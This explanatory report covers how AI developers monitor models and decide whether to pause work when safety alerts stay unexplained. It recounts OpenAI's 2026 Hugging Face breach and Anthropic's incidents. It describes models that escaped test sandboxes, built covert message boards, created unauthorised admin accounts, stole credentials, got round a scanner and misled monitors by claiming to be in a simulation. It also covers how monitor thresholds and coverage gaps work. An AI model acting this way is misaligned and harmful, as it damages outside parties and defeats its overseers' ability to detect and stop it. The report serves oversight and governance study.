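# Keeping staff at work during an unresolved safety concern at AI developers, and how their monitoring teams are governed

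## What has to be decided when a safety concern is open

AI developers employ people to monitor their models and respond when something looks dangerous. On 27 June 2026, the staff on duty at OpenAI received an automatic warning that something inside the company's research network was scanning other machines for open connections. They traced the scanning to a test the company was running on its own models. OpenAI recorded in a technical report two months later that they had advised there was no need to stop the test.

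The staff had found where the activity came from but did not yet know its significance. An unresolved safety concern is a report or alert that may point to serious harm and that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out. Until it is resolved, a company has to decide whether the affected work continues, whether an employee who objects must keep doing it, and how long monitoring staff can stay on duty. AI developers have begun to publish rules about halting work, but they have published far less about objectors and working hours.

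Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. An alert is an automatic notice that a model's behaviour or a system's activity has matched a warning sign. A false alarm is an alert with a harmless cause. The monitoring team watches what a developer's models do, reviews the alerts and passes on the serious ones. Escalation means passing a concern to people with more authority or expertise. On-call responders are employees who must answer urgent alerts during an assigned period, including nights and weekends.

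A decision right is the recognised power to decide a given matter, such as whether to stop a training run. An employee can have a duty to answer an alert without the right to decide what happens next. The responders of 27 June, for example, advised rather than decided. In its action plan after that summer's events, OpenAI committed to clarifying who holds the decision rights over pausing or ending affected work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart.

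### Three questions with separate answers

The affected work may be a training run, a test, or a model that employees use every day. Someone has to decide whether to continue it unchanged, restrict it, or stop it, often before anyone knows what the alert meant. If it stops, someone has to decide later what would justify restarting it.

If a company decides to continue a run that one of its engineers still thinks is dangerous, that decision doesn't settle whether she must keep working on it, may ask for another assignment, or can refuse without losing her job. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, resigned publicly over the dangers of AI. A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times described what followed among his peers, including an appeal from Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, for those still in their jobs to ask "how to use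 your leverage in staying". An employee can resign or comply without any special rule, but anything in between, such as staying on and declining one task, depends on what the employer or the law allows.

Whether or not the company stops the work, it has to decide what hours the monitoring team will keep. Stopping a run can make the team work longer into the night. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the first hours of that day responders shut down six computing units that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had also created. It was 23 July before all work on that family of models was reported as shut down, and OpenAI found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The company therefore needed staff for shutdown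 work over more than a week.

A company may also let a run continue, move the objecting engineer to another project and keep its ordinary shifts. Each choice may be defensible alone, but together they leave the run without the person most inclined to notice its next problem.

### Training, evaluation, internal use and launch

The meaning of a safety concern and what stopping would involve both depend on the stage a model has reached. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe enough, counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as "development". It counts releasing a system to certain users, or applying it to certain real-world tasks, as "deployment". On that definition, a company deploys a model when its own programmers start using it for their work, even if the model is never released to the public.

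**Training** produces the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it receives. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. One concern at this stage is what the model will become, since rewarding a cheat makes the model more likely to repeat it. Another is what the model does during training, because developers now let models practise with working software tools. In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during training through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian).

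A pause can also be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued so the company could study the models' behavior and check its safeguards.

**Evaluation** is testing what a model can do or tends to do. Many tests take place in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions. In its tests of hacking skill, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, so that it could measure the models' full ability before choosing safeguards for release. This makes alerts from evaluations unusually hard to interpret, because a model told to break into a practice target will look like an intruder to any security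 tool. The responder has to judge whether the model is still doing the exercise or has gone outside it, as with the alert of 27 June.

**Internal use** begins when employees put a model to work on the company's own code or research, sometimes with no launch planned. The users are few and skilled, but the model may have access to systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored part of it with new monitoring.

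Fewer rules cover models used inside a company than models released to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that in many cases developers had put no safeguards in place for internal use.

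**Public launch** gives customers access to the model, so strangers can misuse it, and a failure too rare to show up in testing may appear once very many people use it. The typical concern at this stage is a test with a worrying result, or no result yet, when the company has already set a launch date. Holding the model back may not resolve the concern. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to go on training new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a summary of reporting by the news site Axios. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July break-in supports this, since the OpenAI models involved were running in an internal test.

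Developers set out many of their commitments for these stages in a safety framework, a published policy that sets which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability.

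Thresholds suit questions that a company can study for weeks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They are less useful to a responder who has half an hour to decide what to do about a strange log file. OpenAI in effect acknowledged this after July, when it began writing a separate protocol for model misbehaviour to specify which behaviours require escalation and how to respond at each level of severity.

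### The main answers on offer

One option is to continue the work under added safeguards, such as tighter isolation, closer monitoring or fewer permissions. Another is to stop the work unless someone can show that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has adopted a version of the second option for its most severe alerts, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

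A third approach leaves the decision partly to individual workers. They may have a right to refuse, which legally protects a worker who declines a task he or she reasonably believes is dangerous, or stop-work authority, an employer's rule that lets any worker, or a named one, halt a task thought unsafe. The last approach gives the decision to someone independent of the company's managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for something close to this. In an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he suggested mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, a decision the company made itself.

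In practice, developers combine these answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI assessed pieces of work one at a time before letting them resume. Some training and testing of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, met the new standards, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until the company had upgraded the environments they ran in.

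A stop also needs a rule for ending it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, discusses the long-task model whose internal use OpenAI had suspended and then partly restored. The post objects that OpenAI decided to resume using a standard that nobody had properly formalised. The objection has force because, without a standard set beforehand, the people who want the work to resume also decide when it is safe enough.

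The technical means of stopping a model are now more developed than the rules for using them. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still make that decision. The Insider reports that the model OpenAI uses to monitor training can itself send the order to stop, in which case software now holds part of the right to decide.

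### What evidence there is

Company reports contain the most detail and are the only first-hand accounts of many events inside a developer, but the company chooses what goes into them. OpenAI stated that its technical report covers the technical lessons of the July incident and that it was reviewing its response processes separately, so the report is weakest on those processes, which matter most here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The entry for 27 June, for example, gives the advice but no reasons for it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many false alarms have led to a stop. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge how much a cautious rule disrupts work.

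Outside investigators can check a company's account, within the limits of their access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest example so far. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove almost any non-public information from the published text. OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope.

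There were so many records that the team also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which it called often unreliable. METR disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure is also a reason to treat the report as good evidence about the models and almost no evidence about how OpenAI's managers handled the alerts.

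Journalists can reach people whom the company would not put forward. The Irish Times article is based on accounts from a dozen employees, most of them unnamed, at several developers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Readers cannot check these accounts, and staff who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't, so this reporting is better evidence that some staff hold a view than of how many do.

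Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* relies solely on OpenAI's report for its account of 27 June, but it says the on-call staff determined that stopping was not required, where OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. Axios' wording suggests that the staff had the authority to decide, which OpenAI's wording does not establish.

Studies from aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power, medicine and oil fill some of the gaps, especially on fatigue, refusal and speaking up. Those fields have had decades of accidents to learn from, and their investigators often have legal power to obtain records and testimony, which METR did not have. But the studies cover people such as pilots and nurses, who work with hazards whose physical causes are mostly well understood. Evidence that long duty impairs pilots' judgement is a good reason to expect the same of engineers reading model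 logs overnight, but it cannot establish how many hours an engineer should work before going home.

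## How a monitoring team turns model behaviour into an alert

A developer records what its models do, but the models produce far more text than people can read, so an automated monitor scores the records first. A reviewer then looks at whatever scores above a set level. If the matter seems serious, the reviewer grades it and passes it to someone who can act, for example by stopping the run.

The most detailed figures on this process come from Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its own staff were using. The figures cover only one company and one month, and Anthropic has since widened its monitoring.

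### What the company records

The basic record is a transcript of the instructions a model received, its replies, and its tool calls, which are the commands it uses to run code, open files or reach other systems. The transcript may also include the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Engineers call the full sequence of steps on one task a trajectory.

A company can record a trajectory without any person or software reviewing it. In April, Anthropic kept logs of all its reinforcement learning and most of its evaluations, but its main monitoring system did not review them. Separate monitors covered reinforcement learning, though Anthropic warned that these might miss rare incidents. Staff could check the logs later if they had a reason to.

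Anthropic had two monitors for everyday internal use, both built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first checked only the model's output, including its reasoning. It covered most employees and checked all output from the most common agent software, which lets a model carry out long tasks with tools. The second also checked the instructions, but sampled only 25% of the exchanges in which a model acted through that software and 0.2% of other tool use.

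A monitor with a 25% chance of reading each step will read at least one step of a ten-step session about 94% of the time. It is most likely to miss a rare accident that takes a single step.

### What the monitor checks for

The monitor is usually another language model, with instructions describing what counts as suspicious. OpenAI says its monitors check for problems including deception, cheating, copying data out of the company, getting round safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour.

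Older controls examine one action at a time and block it if it breaks a rule. OpenAI found this inadequate for models that work for hours or days. In one case, a scanner blocked a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then reached its goal through a series of steps that the scanner did not detect, and wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session.

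Monitors also differ in when they act. Most of Anthropic's monitoring in April was "offline", meaning that the monitor read transcripts after the model had acted. That is adequate for harm the company can undo. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company added a real-time monitor, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, this monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes up some of a reviewer's time, but one from a blocking monitor also ends the task, so a company has more reason to limit a blocking monitor to a narrow range of behaviour.

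### How the threshold is set

The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises a flag. A team chooses it by running the monitor on transcripts known to be bad and on ordinary traffic, then comparing the results. Anthropic used models it had trained to misbehave, along with invented examples of dangerous reasoning. Its output-only monitor flagged all three of the misbehaving models, 72% of the invented examples and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. In some of the cases it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch the clearer of these cases too.

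Dangerous sessions are so rare that nearly all of a monitor's flags may be false, even at a flag rate of around 1%. In an invented example, a developer's models run 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor detects 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 of the 10 dangerous sessions and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Staff therefore receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

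The table shows what happens when the developer moves the threshold or has an AI model review the flags first. These settings are also invented. The last row assumes that the AI reviewer discards 95% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real ones.

| Setting | Alerts reaching staff per day | Share that are real | Review time per day | Dangerous sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (99% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | about 1,010 | 1% | 168 hours, or 21 shifts | 1 every 10 days |
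| Higher threshold (90% detection, 0.01% false alarms) | about 109 | 8% | 18 hours, or just over 2 shifts | 1 a day |
| Lower threshold (99.9% detection, 1% false alarms) | about 10,010 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours, or 209 shifts | 1 every 100 days |
| Starting threshold, AI reviews first | about 58 | 14% | 10 hours, or just over 1 shift | 2 a day |

The AI reviewer cuts the work from 21 shifts to about one, but the developer then misses 20 times as many dangerous sessions. Using the AI reviewer may still be the better choice, since people reading almost nothing but false alarms for 21 shifts would probably miss some as well. But the developer can't choose sensibly without measuring what the AI reviewer discards.

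Anthropic made a trade of this kind when it let its second monitor reason in writing before giving a verdict. The monitor then flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, and detected 100% of invented dangerous transcripts, up from 92%. But it caught five of seven real transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, down from six. Seven cases are too few to prove much. Anthropic also measured the two sets of figures at different stages of the model's internal use, so part of the rise in flags may come from a change in the traffic.

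A later search by Anthropic shows how rare serious cases can be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, looking for other break-ins like the ones it had disclosed. This first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, involving seven runs, and Anthropic already knew about all four. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts at 10 minutes each.

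### Who reviews a flag

At Anthropic in April, software reviewed the flags first. It filtered out common false alarms, which removed 95% of the second monitor's flags, and then wrote summaries so that the most worrying cases came first. Researchers read around 50 trajectories a week themselves. The section on monitoring does not give total traffic, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the flags those 50 represent.

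Anthropic tested this filtering once, by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached a researcher. It ran no such test on flags from its output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring what else they then removed. The monitor flagged two real cases in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through this route. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that the filters favour behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. If so, the filters worked as designed but still hid incidents that staff would have wanted to see.

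The invented example probably underestimates the time needed to review an alert by allowing only 10 minutes. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one included more than 2,000 actions. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on such a run is relying on a summary, and therefore on the model that wrote it.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's models earn rewards on practice tasks called training environments, and the company uses monitors to check these for flaws that teach the model to cheat. A person had to decide each flagged case, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month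 and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The first person to review an alert may be the user whose work the monitor interrupted. When OpenAI's monitor for long tasks pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, so they can often settle a false alarm quickly. But unlike a separate reviewer, they want the task finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss the alert. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but doesn't say how often users overrode a pause.

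### How staff grade an alert and pass it on

Once a reviewer thinks a flag is real, someone has to decide how serious it is and who should be told. In April Anthropic did this informally. Staff used Slack to report strange behaviour, and weighed various factors to decide how much effort to put into an investigation. They were more likely to put a full team on a major problem and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations worked.

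That approach uses the knowledge of people who understand the models, and it may suit a slow research question. It is a poor fit for a fast-moving break-in, because a message in a channel doesn't oblige any particular person to answer it. A failure may also look rare only because the company monitors so little of the activity where it occurs.

OpenAI set out a more formal route in August 2026. Its monitors aim to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. OpenAI is writing a protocol for model misbehaviour that will also cover attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between models.

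### How a warning falls between two teams

Alignment monitoring examines a model's reasoning and actions to see whether it is doing what its developers intended. Security monitoring is older and covers networks, machines and accounts. Its tools raise an alert when a machine starts contacting other machines on its network or an account shows unusual activity, whether the cause is a thief, a careless engineer or a model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed security monitoring separately from the monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool.

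Security responders look for intruders, while alignment researchers look for misbehaviour by the model. During a test of hacking skill, ruling out an intruder can seem to rule out misbehaviour too. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced the scanning to the company's own test, which made an outside intruder unlikely. They also saw the models using Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, as an improvised message board. This was strong evidence that the models were doing something nobody had asked for, though it did not suggest an outside attacker.

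Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed a model using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took Artifactory offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the models' messages. By 8 July, the models had built a new board.

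The alerts that OpenAI reports from 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from security tools or system monitoring. None came from a monitor reading the text the models had written, although that text often made their aims explicit. People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour in May and June, but the leaders who might have connected the reports did not have them. If security and alignment staff had both been required to check a shared record of open concerns before closing an alert, the July responders might have learned of the May sighting.

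OpenAI similarly acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and its new protocol will name the teams that must take part in a response. Anthropic's real-time monitor narrows the gap differently, by treating an attempted escape from a test environment as a single event, regardless of which team would once have been responsible for it.

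### What developers disclose about coverage and staffing

The July break-in happened in an area of OpenAI's work that its alignment monitoring largely did not cover. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but focused on employees' use of models for coding rather than on research workloads such as training and evaluation. It has since extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools.

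OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the models openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI revised the system after studying the incident, so the claim is about a case it already knew about, and it has not said how many false alarms the same settings would have raised. An earlier page would also have helped only if the responders had acted on it, and the security alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

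Anthropic had a similar gap. Its offline monitoring covered most internal use of agents by April, but the company admitted in August that it had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time and otherwise generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and the office argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would have caught the incidents on their own. The search described above supports that criticism, since one of the four incidents, from January, came to light only after Anthropic found transcripts in August that its first scan had missed.

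Monitoring also had gaps outside evaluations. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. It also describes a case in which permissions were bypassed and Anthropic had no monitoring record to check. Two weeks after the risk report, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

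The companies disclose much less about the people involved. OpenAI's plan for monitoring and incident response does not give the number of alerts, reviewers or minutes per review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, in remarks reproduced by the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic gives a figure of 50 trajectories a week and reports that researchers spent tens of hours checking the automated scorers used in training and testing. Anthropic's section on monitoring gives no headcount or deadline for reviewing a flag. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the calculation in the table with either company's real numbers, or tell whether its reviewers have time to do the job properly.

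### Whether a model's reasoning stays readable

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they are really doing. Newer models' reasoning may become a less reliable guide to their behaviour, and training is one possible cause. If reinforcement learning penalises bad intentions in the chain of thought, a model may learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid training on their models' chain of thought, but both have done it by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects readability to decline if this kind of training pressure becomes strong enough. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its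 runs to train on the chain of thought, and it added technical safeguards against a repeat. When it later used a real-time monitor in training, it modified the monitor so that the model would not learn to evade it.

Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library during a test. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic's new offline monitors missed the incident when tested on it because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic conceded that its first public account of the incidents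 had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The developers reply that written reasoning is still informative and that they do not rely on it alone. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. The filters Anthropic uses to block hacking in a released model would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth, including the one involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's newest models also seem more candid than Mythos 5. When asked about transcripts of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 almost always called the reasoning in them biased, although they were judging another model's reasoning and might be less candid about their own.

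Although this evidence doesn't show a steady decline from one model to the next, it does show that a company can't assume a fall in alerts is good news. Alerts may drop after a change in training because the model is behaving better, or because it has stopped writing down what used to trigger the monitor. To tell which, the company would need to keep testing its monitors on models it knows are misbehaving.

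## Whether the work goes on while an alert is unexplained

Once a serious alert reaches someone with the power to act, the work either stops or continues while staff investigate. The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because the company later published an account with dates. Its staff had three opportunities to stop the work before its models broke into Hugging Face. They let it continue in May and June. In early July they halted part of it, then restarted it two days later.

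### What OpenAI decided between May and July

Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's published chronology shows no halt at that point.

On 27 June, the on-call responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and advised that there was no need to stop it. By then they could see that the models were using the message board and moving across the network through Artifactory, the shared store of software packages.

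On 5 July, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they took it offline for repair. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board. OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking skill on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, according to the company's log, a model reached the internet again.

The restart on 7 July looks like the worst of these decisions, although OpenAI's account describes it in one sentence and gives no reasons. The company had repaired a piece of software, but that does little about models that have learned to look for faults. Some of the models it put back to work had trained while the message board was in use, and they soon built another one.

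The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the models' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked anyone from running them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage, and of the models derived from it.

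OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the break-in ended, which was 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert.

OpenAI concluded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should have". The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this, because OpenAI claimed only that it might have responded sooner. It did respond on 5 July, before the breach, but the breach still happened. An earlier response would have helped only if it had included a stop and someone had then asked whether the models themselves were safe to restart.

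### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI changed its default response to the most severe alerts. These alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment at once. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The old practice let responders leave a test running when they were unsure. Uncertainty is now enough reason to pause it, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous or has even done anything wrong.

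It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders had explained where the scanning came from but had not shown that the cause was harmless. They had found models coordinating without permission and using a software store to get around the network. A hurried reader of the rule might still count the alert as a false alarm because its source had been explained. OpenAI is now writing escalation rules for both kinds of behaviour. If those rules rank them as severe, responders in the same position would have to pause. Otherwise, they could give the same advice again.

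The rule also allows up to an hour's delay, which is longer than its name suggests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. On 11 July, only 26 minutes passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal settings and the models posting its credentials where other models could use them. Stopping the models after an hour would have been too late to prevent that, but it could still have prevented most of the damage, since they kept extending their access until 13 July.

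### Who may stop, who may restart, and what happens if nobody answers

At OpenAI, whoever responds to an alert can now stop an experiment. Authority over larger decisions was still unsettled in August, when the company promised to clarify who may isolate systems or approve a restart. It was also building tools to let responders find and halt every test of a given type across the company. They would have needed these tools in July, when the same behaviour appeared in many separate runs.

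An alert is harder to handle when nobody answers the page. In August OpenAI was working on a system to end evaluations automatically if paged staff did not respond within a short period. Until such a system works, an evaluation continues by default if the responder sleeps through the page. Ending a test automatically is fairly safe because an unfinished test harms nobody. But OpenAI mentioned only evaluations in its plan, and an unanswered alert about a training run can matter more because training changes the model. Control Room, the shutdown system OpenAI described in November, may cover some of that gap, since a monitoring model can reportedly use it to stop training.

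Much more senior people hold the power to restart work. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how many are.

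Outsiders had little chance of forcing the work to stop. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the July break-in was never put on the market.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a more explicit division of powers for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately through one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run.

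Keeping the run stopped would need increasingly senior approval. The employee might have to justify the stop in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. To restart, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. This arrangement makes it easy to stop briefly while guarding against a careless restart. OpenAI did nearly the opposite in July, when the on-call staff advised against stopping and the tests resumed two days after a serious compromise.

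The proposal would be harder to adopt at a company. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, a single government project could set its thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it.

### When stopping is worth the cost

The choice comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *L* the loss that stopping now would avoid, and *c* the cost of stopping. If the company continues, it can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. If it stops, it pays *c* whether or not the alert was real. It should therefore stop when

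*p* × *L* > *c*

When only one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier worked example, *p* is 1% and stopping is worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent is more than 100 times the cost of stopping. If halting a test for a day wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, the company should halt it only to avoid a loss of more than $5 million. A model that is breaking into another company could easily cause that much harm in a day, while one that cheats on a coding exercise is unlikely to.

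*L* covers only the harm that stopping now would prevent. If a model has already copied a database, stopping it does not bring the data back, so *L* covers only what the model might do next. If staff will understand the alert in half an hour and can stop the run then, they need only compare the damage that could happen in that half-hour with the cost of a half-hour pause. Pausing for half an hour instead of abandoning the run lowers both the cost and the damage that could be prevented, but it usually lowers the cost much more, which is the best argument for OpenAI's rule.

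A short pause can be worthwhile even when the possible harm is unlikely, if that harm would be permanent. Staff can often resume a paused test from a saved point and lose little except time. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of four private code repositories. The argument for pausing is weaker when a model might only delete files that the company has backed up.

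Allowing partial stops changes the answer more than any argument about probabilities does. Suppose cutting off a model's network access while leaving it running removes 90% of the possible loss at 10% of the cost of a full stop. These percentages are invented. The table shows how large *L* must be for each choice to be worthwhile.

| Probability that the alert is real | Full stop beats doing nothing | Cutting access beats doing nothing | Full stop beats cutting access |
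|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 100 × *c* | above 11 × *c* | above 900 × *c* |
| 10% | above 10 × *c* | above 1.1 × *c* | above 90 × *c* |
| 50% | above 2 × *c* | above 0.2 × *c* | above 18 × *c* |

At a probability of 1%, cutting access is the best choice for any loss between 11 and 900 times the cost of a full stop. OpenAI is preparing a similar system for training, in which the severity of a problem determines whether staff contain it immediately, correct it during the run, or wait until the next run.

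But the table assumes that the restriction holds. The repairs of 5 and 6 July were also a partial stop, and a model was back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. If cutting access removes only 20% of the loss, *L* must exceed 50 times the cost, rather than 11 times, before the restriction is worthwhile at 1%. Restrictions are least useful against the models that prompt the most serious alerts, because those models have shown some skill at getting round them.

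Repeated alerts can strengthen or weaken the case for pausing work. When the same harmless quirk sets off an alert every day, staff learn that this particular alert means little and can reasonably stop pausing for it. But different signs of the same problem quickly raise the probability that it is real. Suppose that probability is 1% after the first sign, and each further sign is five times as likely to appear if the problem is real as if it is not. A second sign raises the probability to about 5%, and a third to about 20%. The potential loss needed to justify a pause then falls from 100 times what the pause itself would lose to about 5 times.

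OpenAI had a sighting in May, an alert in June and a compromised server in July. A team that knew of only one could have defended carrying on at 1%. Someone who knew of all three would have had much more reason to stop. The signs overlapped, though, so the true increase was probably smaller than in this example.

The risk of continuing work during doubtful alerts also accumulates. If each alert has a 1% chance of being real and staff keep working during 70 of them, the chance that at least one was real is about 50%.

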